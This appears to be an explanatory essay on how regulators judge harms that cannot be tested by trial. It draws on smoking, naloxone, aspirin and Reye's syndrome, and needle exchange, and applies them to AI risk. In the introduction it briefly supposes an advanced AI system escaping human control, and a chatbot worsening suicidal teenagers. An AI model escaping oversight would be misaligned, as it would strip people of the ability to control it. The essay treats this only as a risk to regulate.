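# Regulating AI risks that cannot ethically be tested: what public health decisions show

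## How regulators rank evidence, and why some trials cannot be run

Regulators often have to judge whether something causes harm without the experiment that would settle the question, because running it would be unethical. Smoking is the classic example. Lung cancer deaths rose through the first half of the twentieth century, and when the British researchers Doll and Hill (1950) began studying the cause, the two current explanations were tobacco and air pollution from car exhausts, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Cigarette smoking and some kinds of pollution had both increased over the same decades, so the timing could not show which explanation was right.

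A decisive trial of whether smoking causes lung cancer would recruit several thousand young non-smokers, randomly assign half of them to smoke a packet a day for thirty years, and count the cancers in each group. Nobody could ethically run that trial, so doctors had to rely on figures like those set out by Burney (1959), then US Surgeon General: 7 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among people who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who had largely invented the theory of randomised experiments, remained unconvinced that smoking was the cause. He suggested that some inherited trait might dispose people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

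Governments now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might make them worse, or let an advanced system escape human control to study the results. Public health officials have decades of experience deciding such questions using other evidence. We start with the evidence that the missing trial would have provided.

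### What random assignment adds

A randomised trial assigns people or places to a measure by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by the measure. If a coin toss decides the group for each of 10,000 people, the two groups will have about the same number of coal miners, heavy drinkers and carriers of any common gene, including genes nobody has discovered. Without randomisation, a researcher can adjust for factors she has recorded, such as age and occupation, but not for those nobody thought to record. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference between the groups luck would plausibly produce.

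In an observational study, researchers record what happens without deciding who gets which exposure, which allows two kinds of error. One is confounding, in which something linked to both the exposure and the outcome makes one look like the cause of the other. Fisher's inherited trait would be a confounder because it would make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers would then die of lung cancer more often even if cigarettes were harmless.

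Selection bias distorts results when the people who enter a programme or study differ from the comparison group. The American Tobacco Company ran two studies that found no excess deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that the committee that wrote the US government's 1964 report on smoking dismissed both studies for "major defects". The company had compared its workers with the general population, and almost any workforce would look healthy in that comparison because the general population includes people too ill to hold a job.

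Trials have faults too. They can fail to keep patients from knowing which treatment they got, and can be too small, as *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* points out. Size matters most for rare harms because it affects statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a harm strikes one person in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 participants will most likely record no cases, which provides almost no evidence about whether the harm is real.

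### Four reasons a trial may be out of reach

The simplest reason a trial cannot be run is that it would expose people to a suspected harm, as a trial of smoking would. But because people smoke anyway, researchers can follow smokers and non-smokers through life, or ask people who are already ill about their past smoking. They can also randomly assign smokers to receive help with quitting, which is ethically acceptable because it aims to remove a suspected harm.

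A trial can also be hard to justify because the control group would have to go without a measure that probably protects people. Withholding the measure becomes harder to justify as the early evidence for it gets stronger. Researchers can still compare two versions of the measure. If supplies are short, they can use a lottery to decide who gets it first, and if towns adopt it at different dates, they can compare the early towns with the late ones.

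The obstacle to a trial is often practical as much as moral. A national tax or legal age limit applies to everyone on the same day, which leaves no control group inside the country. Researchers must instead compare the country with its own past or with a neighbour that did not change its law. The nursing-home paper notes that randomly assigning homes to for-profit or public owners would be neither ethical nor feasible.

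Some harms cannot be undone. An ethics committee can approve a small trial of a risky drug because doctors can stop the trial and the damage stays with volunteers who accepted the risk. If someone released an engineered virus, nobody could reliably stop it or limit the damage to people who had consented. If the event has never happened, researchers also have no past cases to study, so they cannot use the methods that worked for smoking. They can only study a stand-in outcome that is safe to measure, and their argument then depends on how closely that outcome tracks the actual harm.

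### Comparisons without a coin toss

Early smoking research relied on case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who have an outcome with those of similar people who do not. Doll and Hill cited a German example from 1939, in which Müller found 56 heavy smokers and only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer. Interpreting those numbers requires knowing how much healthy men of the same age smoked, which the controls show.

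Suppose 90 of 100 patients smoke, compared with 50 of 100 controls. The odds of smoking are 9 to 1 among the patients and 1 to 1 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 9. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the rate of disease in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people. Case-control studies are fast because researchers start with people who are already sick, instead of following 100,000 people for years to collect a few dozen cases.

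Its weak point is the choice of controls. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gives a colleague's example, in which researchers ask patients having ulcer surgery about recent domestic crises and use hernia patients as controls. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The hernia patients will therefore include too few men with recent crises, and repeating the study in the same way a hundred times would repeat the mistake.

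Fisher made a similar complaint about smoking research. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he granted that the first results had made a good case for further investigation, but objected that what followed was largely more observations of the same kind. He had a point, but by the early 1960s the evidence was no longer mostly of one kind. The 1964 report drew on 25 case-control studies, with a combined odds ratio of 5.43, and on seven cohort studies, which record people's habits first and then follow them. In the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers. Individual case-control results varied widely, from 0.8 to 35.4, but the cohort results ranged from 4.9 to 20.2 and did not depend on patients' memories or on hospital controls.

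Joseph Berkson, an American statistician, also criticized the cohort studies, arguing that the way they selected participants could have created the gap between smokers and nonsmokers. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes how the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959. They argued that a gap caused by selection should shrink over time as the initial differences wear off, but the gap in the data had widened.

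A natural experiment is a change in law, service or circumstance, not made for research, that lets researchers compare people affected with people not affected. Hill described one at a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among roughly a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with about one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who joined after that year had developed nasal cancer. Hill thought people would readily call this proof of a grave hazard, even though nobody had identified the substance responsible.

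Researchers use an interrupted time series to test whether an outcome's level or trend changed when a measure began. For example, they might fit a line to monthly deaths over the three years before a new law, extend it past the law's starting date, and compare it with the deaths that followed. This accounts for gradual changes that were already under way, such as a habit becoming less common, but it cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month.

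Difference-in-differences brings in a comparison group to handle that problem. The method subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Take two invented regions, one of which bans a toxic household product, and count poisonings per year:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the ban | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Region without the ban | 40 | 36 | −4 |
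| Estimated effect of the ban | | | −11 |

Poisonings in the first region fell by 15 after the ban, but judging by the other region, they would probably have fallen by four anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the ban's effect. The estimate of 11 assumes that without the ban both regions would have changed alike, which could mean by the same number or by the same percentage. Poisonings in the second region fell by 10%. The same percentage fall would have taken the first region to 45, which makes the effect 10 instead of 11. Researchers check the assumption by looking at whether the two regions moved together in earlier years, but nobody can observe what would have happened in the first region without the ban.

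### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

None of these designs rules out Fisher's inherited trait, because a critic can always propose a factor that nobody has measured. Zwahlen calls this the hardest objection Cornfield and his colleagues faced. They answered it by asking how strong such a factor would need to be.

Suppose cigarettes do nothing and a hidden trait X does all the damage. Let a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry X. Let people with X die of lung cancer at the rate r₁, and people without it at the lower rate r₀. The death rate of smokers divided by that of non-smokers is then

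[p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀].

This fraction is largest when r₀ is zero, meaning that only people with X get the disease, and it then equals p₁/p₀. So if smokers die of lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference. If 10% of non-smokers carry X, at least 90% of smokers must carry it, and if 12% of non-smokers do, the explanation fails because the share of smokers would have to be 108%. Cornfield and his colleagues put heavy smokers' risk at about sixty times that of non-smokers, so X would have to be sixty times as common among them. They concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested", as quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021).

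The argument shows that any factor of the kind Fisher suggested would have to separate smokers from non-smokers almost completely, though it does not refute him outright. Such a trait ought to be easy to notice.

Half a century later Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, made the test both more general and more demanding. Cornfield's version assumed a single trait that people either have or lack. Theirs allows any number of hidden factors of any kind. Call a the number of times commoner the hidden factor is among exposed people, and b the number of times it multiplies the risk of disease. The largest relative risk that such a factor can produce by itself is

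ab / (a + b − 1).

Put a = b = 9, the least that Cornfield's reasoning would demand, and the result is 81/17, or about 4.8. A factor that strong would explain only part of a ninefold risk and would leave smoking with a true relative risk of at least 1.9. To explain everything, the formula has to reach the observed relative risk, RR. Setting a equal to b and solving a² = RR(2a − 1) gives

a = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

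*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) notes that VanderWeele and Ding named this quantity the E-value in 2017. For a relative risk of 9, it is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be about 17.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and also multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 17.5. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher.

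Smaller effects are much easier to explain away. Hill noted that smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and that diet or lack of exercise might conceivably account for much of the difference. A relative risk of 2 has an E-value of about 3.4. Many of the effects that regulators argue over are about that size, so the very large relative risk of lung cancer among smokers can make this method seem to settle questions more often than it does.

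The E-value also concerns only confounding, so a study with badly chosen controls can have a large E-value and still be wrong. It is a threshold and does not give the probability that a confounder of the required strength exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) makes this criticism. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name plausible confounders and to compare the E-value with the known strength of similar factors. Readers need that comparison to judge whether an E-value of 3.4 is large.

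### Hierarchies, Hill's considerations and GRADE

Regulators usually have several studies of different designs to judge. Many sort them with an evidence hierarchy, which ranks study designs by how well they guard against error. Randomised trials are usually near the top, typically followed by cohort studies, case-control studies, and then reports of single cases and expert opinion.

Such rankings were developed for treatments, where trials are usually possible, and they fit harmful exposures badly. An international group on concussion in sport used one of them, the Oxford levels of evidence, and did not accept that repeated blows to the head cause chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* objects that the Oxford levels were meant to guide clinical decisions, not to judge environmental exposures.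 The objection is fair, because researchers cannot ethically randomise people to blows to the head, and the lack of such a trial is therefore no evidence that the blows are safe.

Hill's 1965 lecture took another route. He proposed nine things to consider before moving from "these go together" to "this causes that":

- **Strength:** how large the relative risk is.
- **Consistency:** whether different people, in different places and by different methods, find the same thing.
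- **Specificity:** whether the exposure goes with one disease in particular.
- **Temporality:** whether the exposure came before the disease.
- **Biological gradient:** whether more exposure brings more disease, as with cigarettes per day.
- **Plausibility:** whether current biology can explain the link, which Hill said nobody should demand.
- **Coherence:** whether a causal reading conflicts with what is known about the disease.
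- **Experiment:** whether disease falls when the exposure stops.
- **Analogy:** whether something similar is already known to cause similar harm.

Hill insisted that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable and that none could prove causation. For him, the main question was whether any other explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect did. Textbooks nevertheless presented the viewpoints as "criteria", and *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes the way students learn them as a checklist, with no method for deciding when an item is met.

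GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is a system for rating evidence. More than 110 organisations that write clinical guidelines endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A panel rates its certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating for risk of bias, imprecise results, inconsistency between studies, evidence about the wrong people or outcomes, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A high rating means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while a very low rating means it thinks the true effect is probably substantially different.

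A panel may also raise the rating of observational evidence that has no serious flaws. It may raise the rating one level for a relative risk above 2 (or below 0.5) and two levels for a relative risk above 5 (or below 0.2). It may also do so for a dose-response gradient, or when the likely confounders would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. These rules put several of Hill's considerations, and part of Cornfield's argument, into a form a committee can apply. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, with a relative risk of about nine and a steep gradient, would rise from low to high without a trial.

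### Naloxone: a strong recommendation on very weak evidence

GRADE panels separately judge the strength of the recommendation. "Strong" means that all or almost all well-informed people would choose the recommended option, and "conditional" or "weak" means that most would. A strong recommendation usually needs good evidence, but in 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) made one without it.

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. When WHO published *Community management of opioid overdose*, the drug was available mostly in hospitals and ambulances, while people were dying at home in front of friends. The guideline recommended giving naloxone, and training in its use, to anyone likely to witness an overdose, including people who use opioids and their families. This is an example of harm reduction, a policy approach that lowers the damage done by a risky activity without requiring people to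 stop it. WHO rated the recommendation as strong and the evidence for it as very low. Its *Consolidated guidelines on HIV, viral hepatitis and STI prevention* (2022) kept both ratings.

The two ratings measure different things. Decades of hospital use had shown that naloxone reverses overdoses, but research on whether giving it to bystanders reduces deaths was limited. In *World Health Organization Recommendations for Community Management of Opioid Overdose*, a review for emergency physicians, Ingalsbe (2016) called the evidence slim and attributed the strong rating to the size of the potential benefit. The potential harm was small, since naloxone has minimal effects in people who have not taken opioids.

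Researchers did attempt a trial. N-ALIVE gave naloxone to randomly selected former heroin injectors as they left prison, and its pilot had randomised 1,500 people by October 2014, according to IDPC's *Take-home emergency naloxone to prevent deaths from heroin overdose* (2014). The full-scale trial never took place. Naloxone is hard to test this way in any case, because carriers may use the kit to revive someone else, and a count of deaths among carriers would miss that. Later evidence has been largely observational. The ACMD, which advises the British government on drugs, reported an association between naloxone use and fewer overdose deaths, and also found that England did not collect its naloxone supply data uniformly. In April 2026 WHO (2026) announced that it was updating the overdose guideline, with the full text due in late 2026 or early 2027.

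Guideline methodologists object to strong recommendations based on low certainty evidence. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* argues that a panel unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms can hardly be confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. Yet *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined one suite of national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies at all. Once an authority tells everyone to adopt a measure, it also becomes harder to justify a control group, so the trial that could have improved the evidence may never take place.

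GRADE allows exceptions. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* describes two of them: a serious threat to health, and a choice between roughly equivalent options when one is clearly safer or cheaper. Naloxone fits the first, since an untreated overdose can kill within minutes and the drug does little harm if the bystander has misjudged the situation. But panels may stretch this exception. In five of the guidelines in the national suite, every strong recommendation rested on low or very low certainty evidence, or on none. Three of the five dealt with emergencies, but another dealt with nutrition screening in hospitals, where the urgency is less clear.

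### When is weak evidence enough to act?

The naloxone panel considered the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much evidence to require. Hill had defended the same practice in 1965. He said that, on scientific grounds, evidence should be judged on its merits regardless of the consequences, but that people who must act will apply different standards to different actions. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a factory. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked at home.

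A simple rule from decision theory makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Acting against a hazard that turns out to be unreal costs C, and failing to act against a real one costs L. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and not acting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If missing a real hazard is nine times as bad as acting needlessly (C = 1, L = 9), a regulator should act on any probability of harm above 10%. A panel could therefore doubt that something is harmful and still consistently recommend restricting it. In 1995, a US panel endorsed needle exchange on the basis of studies that were individually weak. The decision was defensible partly because being wrong would have done little harm.

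The rule is hard to apply. Neither the E-value nor a GRADE rating gives p, so somebody has to use judgement to estimate it from the evidence. The costs are also open to dispute, and the people who would bear C are often organised and vocal. Cornfield and his colleagues remarked that similar findings about a new product with no large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it would have been accepted as beyond dispute.

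The rule also leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. Keep C = 1 and L = 9, and put the probability of a real hazard at 20%. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.8 and never acting has an expected loss of 1.8, so a regulator following the rule would act now. Suppose, though, that a study will give the true answer in a year, and that a tenth of the total harm would occur in that time. Waiting for the study, and then acting only if the hazard is real, has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, which is lower than either. If the harm is instead irreversible and all of it happens during that year, waiting has an expected loss of 1.8, the same as never acting.

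Both versions assume that the study is finished on time and that the government acts on its findings. Zwahlen noted that a ban on smoking in public places took effect in the Swiss canton of Bern in July 2009, almost fifty years after Cornfield and his colleagues published their paper.

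## Aspirin and Reye's syndrome: warning parents on case-control evidence

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, almost always in children, and usually as they are recovering from flu or chickenpox. It starts with heavy vomiting and can progress quickly through confusion and delirium to coma. Of the US patients reported from 1981 to 1997, 31% died (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999, *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997*). Before 1980, about one American child in 100,000 developed the illness each year.

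During the 1970s some doctors began to suspect that aspirin, which parents had been giving to feverish children for decades, contributed to Reye's syndrome. To test this in a randomised trial, researchers would have had to give aspirin to half of a group of children with flu, despite suspecting that it might kill some of them, when another fever drug, acetaminophen (paracetamol), was readily available. Because the syndrome is so rare, the trial would also have had to be enormous. Trials to detect rare harms among chatbot users would have to be enormous for the same reason.

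### What the studies found

Researchers turned to case-control studies, which compare children who have a disease with similar children who don't. In the first, from Arizona, *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use* (1980) compared seven patients with 16 classmates who had also been ill during a flu outbreak. All seven patients had taken salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin, compared with eight of the classmates. In Michigan, *Aspirin as a Risk Factor in Reye's Syndrome* (1982) found that 24 of 25 patients had taken aspirin, compared with 34 of 46 controls. The controls were of the same age, race and school grade as the patients and had had a similar viral illness.

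*Reye Syndrome* (1980), a bulletin from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), reported the results of the largest early study, done in Ohio. Among patients, 97% (95 of 98) had taken salicylates, compared with 71% of controls (114 of 160), who came from the same classroom or neighbourhood and had been ill at about the same time. After adjusting for fever, headache and sore throat, the Ohio researchers estimated a relative risk of 11.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 47.5. The interval was wide because only three patients had not taken salicylates. CDC reported that a second Michigan study, from the winter of 1980–81, again found the association.

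In 1984 the US Public Health Service ran a more careful pilot study. Hurwitz, Barrett and colleagues (1985), in *Public Health Service Study on Reye's Syndrome and Medications*, enrolled 30 patients, whose diagnoses an expert panel confirmed, and 145 controls matched for age, race and type of illness. Their counts give the odds ratio directly:

| | Took salicylates | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
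| Patients | 28 | 2 | 28/2 = 14 |
| Controls | 66 | 79 | 66/79 = 0.84 |

Dividing 14 by 0.84 gives an odds ratio of about 17. The published figure is 16.1, probably because the researchers allowed for the matching. Its lower 95% confidence limit is 4.6. The E-value is how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both aspirin use and Reye's syndrome to explain away the link between them. It is about 32 for the published estimate and nearly 9 for the lower limit.

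The estimated risk depended heavily on the choice of controls. Hurwitz and colleagues drew them from four sources, and CDC's *Reye Syndrome Pilot Study* gives the share of each group that had taken salicylates: 23% of hospital inpatients, 28% of emergency-room patients, 59% of schoolmates and 51% of children found through random telephone dialling. The odds ratio is about 10 using only the schoolmates and about 47 using only the inpatients. The size of the risk was therefore quite uncertain, but even the lowest estimate was large.

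The main study ran from January 1985 to May 1986 in 70 hospitals. The protocol required at least 100 patients, but the study found only 33 because the disease was disappearing. CDC reported that the odds ratio was again high and that none of the suspected biases explained it. Risk also rose with dose. Even two ordinary 325 mg tablets a day for a child weighing 40 kg were associated with a sevenfold increase in risk, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1988).

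### Could something other than aspirin explain the result?

Aspirin manufacturers and some pediatricians had reasonable objections to the early studies. One was recall bias, which arises when people with an outcome remember past exposures differently from people without it. A mother whose child is in a coma will go over the past week hour by hour, while a mother whose child had an ordinary cold may have forgotten what she gave him. The Ohio interviewers made this worse by usually reaching the patients' parents sooner than the controls' parents.

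If better memory had produced the result, patients' parents should also have reported more use of other medicines, but in Ohio 16% of patients had taken acetaminophen, compared with 32% of controls. This check is imperfect, since a family that has given aspirin has less need of a second fever drug. The pilot's hospital controls provide a better check. Their parents also had a sick child in hospital and a reason to think back, yet they reported less aspirin use than the parents of schoolmates.

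Forgetting is also an implausible explanation for the difference between patients and controls. If the pilot's controls had taken salicylates as often as the patients (93%), about 135 of them would have taken the drug. Only 66 parents reported it, so about half of the parents who gave it would have had to forget. Belay and colleagues also had blood test results, which don't depend on memory. They found detectable salicylate in 82% of the 531 patients with a reported result, although the surveillance system had no controls for comparison.

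A second objection, made in an industry-sponsored report in *Pediatrics* in June 1982, was that the early symptoms of Reye's syndrome might have led parents to give aspirin. But all 95 of the Ohio patients who took salicylates had taken some before the vomiting that usually marks the start of the syndrome. Parents might still have given more aspirin to children with worse flu. But in Michigan, the difference in aspirin use remained when researchers also matched the children by their highest temperature (14 of 14 patients against 14 of 19 controls). In the pilot, the patients' first illness tended to be milder than the controls'.

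Critics also questioned the diagnosis, because several inherited metabolic disorders look much like Reye's syndrome and doctors in 1980 often could not tell them apart. If misdiagnosis was equally likely whether or not a child had taken aspirin, it would have weakened the association by adding children to the case group whose illness aspirin did not cause. It would have exaggerated the association only if doctors who had heard about aspirin were more likely to diagnose Reye's syndrome in a child who had taken it.

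*New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome* (1989) tested for bias by reviewing medical records. The researchers also matched children for severity of symptoms, added a comparison group with a different condition to check recall, and searched every hospital in one region for cases that doctors had not reported. Of 24 patients, 88% had taken aspirin, compared with 17% of 48 controls (odds ratio 35, 95% confidence interval 4.2 to 288). The study was the most thorough answer to the critics, and it appeared three years after the government made warning labels compulsory.

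### Four years from petition to label

In November 1980, CDC advised parents to "use caution" with salicylates. A year later, its panel of outside experts recommended avoiding them where possible for chickenpox and during flu outbreaks. The panel accepted that the studies had flaws but thought they were unlikely to explain such a strong and consistent association.

In January 1982, three representatives of Schering-Plough, which made a children's aspirin, visited the American Academy of Pediatrics three hours before its newsletter went to press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987). The academy's director recalled them saying that the newsletter's item about Reye's syndrome would bring a serious lawsuit. He pulled the item, then sent out an advisory the next month.

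Judge Wright (1984), in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Commissioner, Food & Drug Administration*, described much of what happened next. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a warning label in March 1982 and sued in May. In June the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, told the FDA to require one, and the Surgeon General advised against giving salicylates to children with flu or chickenpox. Schweiker signed a proposed rule on September 20, which then went to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviewed new regulations for cost-effectiveness.

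According to the Los Angeles Times, James Tozzi, an official at the budget office, heard the aspirin makers' complaint, consulted an outside scientist and told the FDA, "You have not made your case." The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2011), Tozzi's own organisation, disputes that he rejected the rule and points out that Schweiker withdrew it. Schweiker did so on November 18, while the budget office was still reviewing the rule.

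His stated reason was that the academy of pediatrics had changed its position. In June its committee on infectious diseases had found a "high probability" that aspirin contributed to the syndrome. In November its executive board asked the government to delay labels until the evidence was more conclusive. The Committee on the Care of Children, funded by Schering-Plough and another aspirin maker, had pressed the academy hard. The current and former chairmen of the infectious-disease committee resigned from it, and the former chairman, Edward Mortimer, wrote that the board had decided without adequately examining the facts.

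The FDA kept advising parents but declined to require a warning label, reasoning that evidence too weak to justify a label might still justify public education. A government can sensibly ask for more evidence before compelling a company than before giving advice. But the government also weakened its advice. In October 1983, after officials met the Aspirin Foundation, the manufacturers' association, the government put 470,000 supermarket pamphlets into a warehouse. These had called aspirin unwise in most cases for a child with a viral illness. The replacement pamphlet's answer to whether parents should avoid aspirin for flu symptoms began "Not necessarily".

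The courts gave the petitioners little help. A district judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 1983. In July 1984 Wright's appeals court also refused to order a label, because Congress had given that scientific judgement to the FDA. But it said the agency's pace looked "unreasonably dilatory" and sent the question of delay back to the district court.

The pilot study ended the deadlock. In January 1985 the Institute of Medicine, which was overseeing the research, recommended steps to protect the public before the full study was complete, as CDC's *Reye Syndrome* update reported that month. Schweiker's successor, Margaret Heckler, asked manufacturers to add warnings voluntarily. *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992) describes checks on compliance that gave conflicting results. The Health Research Group telephoned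 53 drugstores that winter and found that none had labelled aspirin, while the FDA reported in the autumn that 68% of children's aspirin on the shelves carried the new wording. Many of the new labels told parents to consult a doctor without mentioning Reye's syndrome.

In March 1986, the FDA issued a rule requiring aspirin labels to name Reye's syndrome from that summer. Under the plan described in the Los Angeles Times' *'Agreement in Principle' Reached on Aspirin Label Telling of Reye's Syndrome*, the rule would expire after two years unless renewed. The FDA made it permanent in 1988. The Aspirin Foundation had asked the government to keep the main study open until it had 200 patients. The study's lead researcher estimated that finding even 100 would take at least six years.

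### Why did the disease disappear?

Reported cases fell by more than 99% in under two decades. The 1984 figure below is CDC's preliminary count, and the rest come from Belay and colleagues.

| Year | Reported US cases |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 555 |
| 1984 | 190 |
| 1985–86 | just under 100 a year |
| 1987–93 | at most 36 a year |
| 1994–97 | at most 2 a year |

Much of this fall came before the mandatory label. That timing is evidence against the label as the main cause of the decline, but only weak evidence against aspirin as a cause of the syndrome, because parents had been hearing warnings since 1980. Soumerai and colleagues found that newspaper, magazine and medical coverage jumped in 1982, just as the incidence dropped, and they attributed much of the early change to the press. The industry's fight against the label helped keep the story in the news.

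A simple before-and-after comparison is still weak evidence, since 1980 was the peak year and earlier annual totals had been as low as 236. The breakdown by age and preceding illness is more persuasive. CDC found that the whole decline from 1981 to 1984 was among children under 10, whose parents choose their medicines. Cases among 10- to 19-year-olds rose in 1984, a heavy flu year. Among the under-10s, cases that followed chickenpox dropped from 77 to 26, although chickenpox was about as common as before. A milder flu virus would not produce that pattern. Britain issued its own warning in June 1986, and cases then fell there too.

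Some researchers still doubt that aspirin causes Reye's syndrome. *Aspirin and Reye syndrome*, a 2007 review, argues that the evidence does not establish causation, that a virus may have changed, and that an inherited disorder or a misdiagnosis could explain nearly all recent cases. Better diagnosis probably did remove some children from the count, but it cannot easily explain why patients in the American studies had taken aspirin so much more often than controls.

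The main contrary study came from Australia, where Orlowski, Campbell and Goldstein found that only 4 of 49 patients had taken aspirin, compared with 3 of 94 controls. They relied on hospital records, which are a poorer guide to medicines taken at home than interviews with parents. With seven aspirin users in total, the study also had very little statistical power. The odds ratio is about 2.7, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 13. The study does show that doctors were diagnosing Reye's syndrome in many children with no record of taking aspirin. Current medical advice has not changed, and *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*, a 2026 review, still rules out aspirin for under-18s with a viral illness, apart from a few specific conditions.

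### How many children died during the delay?

Published estimates come from the campaigners. Sidney Wolfe, director of the Health Research Group, told Congress in March 1985 that there had been more than 610 cases and 175 deaths since early 1982. The count includes everyone who fell ill, whether or not a label would have saved them. It starts before Schweiker proposed a rule and stops more than a year before labels became compulsory.

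A rough correction is possible. If 93% of patients had taken salicylates and the drug multiplied their risk by 16, it caused about 88% of all cases, or around 150 of the 175 deaths. If a label had persuaded half of the families still using aspirin to switch to acetaminophen, it would have prevented about 75 deaths. The figure of half is a guess, and it is hard to check because cases fell further after 1985 at the same time as both the labels and a second wave of press coverage.

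The government had to weigh those deaths against the harm a mistaken warning might do. The Committee on the Care of Children predicted panic, late diagnosis and fatal overdoses of other medicines. The overdose risk was real, since too much acetaminophen is dangerous, but acetaminophen was already in common use and was as cheap and easy to buy as aspirin. Officials could have required the label in 1982 and withdrawn it if the pilot study had found no link.

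## Needle exchange in the United States: judging a pattern of evidence

In 1988, Congress barred federal funding for needle exchange programmes, which give people who inject drugs sterile needles and syringes in return for used ones. The ban would stay unless health officials found that the programmes prevented the spread of HIV and did not encourage illegal drug use. Supporters therefore had to show both a benefit and the absence of a harm, whereas the aspirin campaigners had needed to show that a product did harm before the FDA required labels to name Reye's syndrome in 1986.

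HIV spreads between people who inject drugs because a little blood stays in a shared syringe, even after rinsing. Drug injection accounted for 28% of US AIDS cases in 1993, up from 12% in 1981, according to the National Academies. People shared partly because clean needles were hard to get. Nine states required a prescription, and laws against drug paraphernalia discouraged people from carrying their own.

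An exchange could reduce infections in two ways. It gives people more clean needles, so they have less need to share. It also takes used needles out of circulation sooner, so a shared needle has passed through fewer hands and is less likely to carry the virus. Opponents feared that free needles would draw in new users by making injecting look safe and officially approved.

### What else must be true if the programme works?

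Congress asked for a review of the evidence, and the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine convened a panel. Its report, *Preventing HIV Transmission* (1995), identified technical, ethical and logistical obstacles to a randomised trial. Before-and-after comparisons were also hard to interpret, because cities usually started several HIV measures at once.

Earlier reviewers had graded the studies one by one. In 1993, a University of California team found 21 studies on HIV rates and scored each from 1 to 5. Only two scored 3 or better. The team concluded that the research did not clearly show that exchanges reduced infections, and that such research probably never could.

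The panel thought that adding up weak studies would not help, since they might all err in the same direction. But it rejected the view that only a trial could provide adequate evidence, which it said amounted to "denying the possibility of learning from experience". It proposed closely examining a few well-studied programmes to see whether the facts about each fitted together.

Suppose new HIV infections fall among people who use an exchange. The fall alone is weak evidence, but if the exchange was responsible, several other things should also be true:

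- The exchange was actually operating.
- It exchanged enough needles to matter.
- It reached a substantial share of the city's injectors.
- People who used it took fewer risks, such as sharing.
- The people who used it most reduced their risks most.

The panel's first step, which it called "ruling in" the programme, was to check that an exchange had handed out needles. Without that, even good HIV data could not show that the exchange had caused a fall in HIV. The second step was to list rival explanations and look for data that contradicted them.

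Some of these conditions are much more informative than others, and the most useful findings are those that would be surprising if the exchange did nothing. A popular exchange will hand out many needles whether or not it prevents HIV, so a high count is necessary but is weak evidence. Greater benefit among people who visit more often is better evidence, although cautious people might both visit more often and share needles less.

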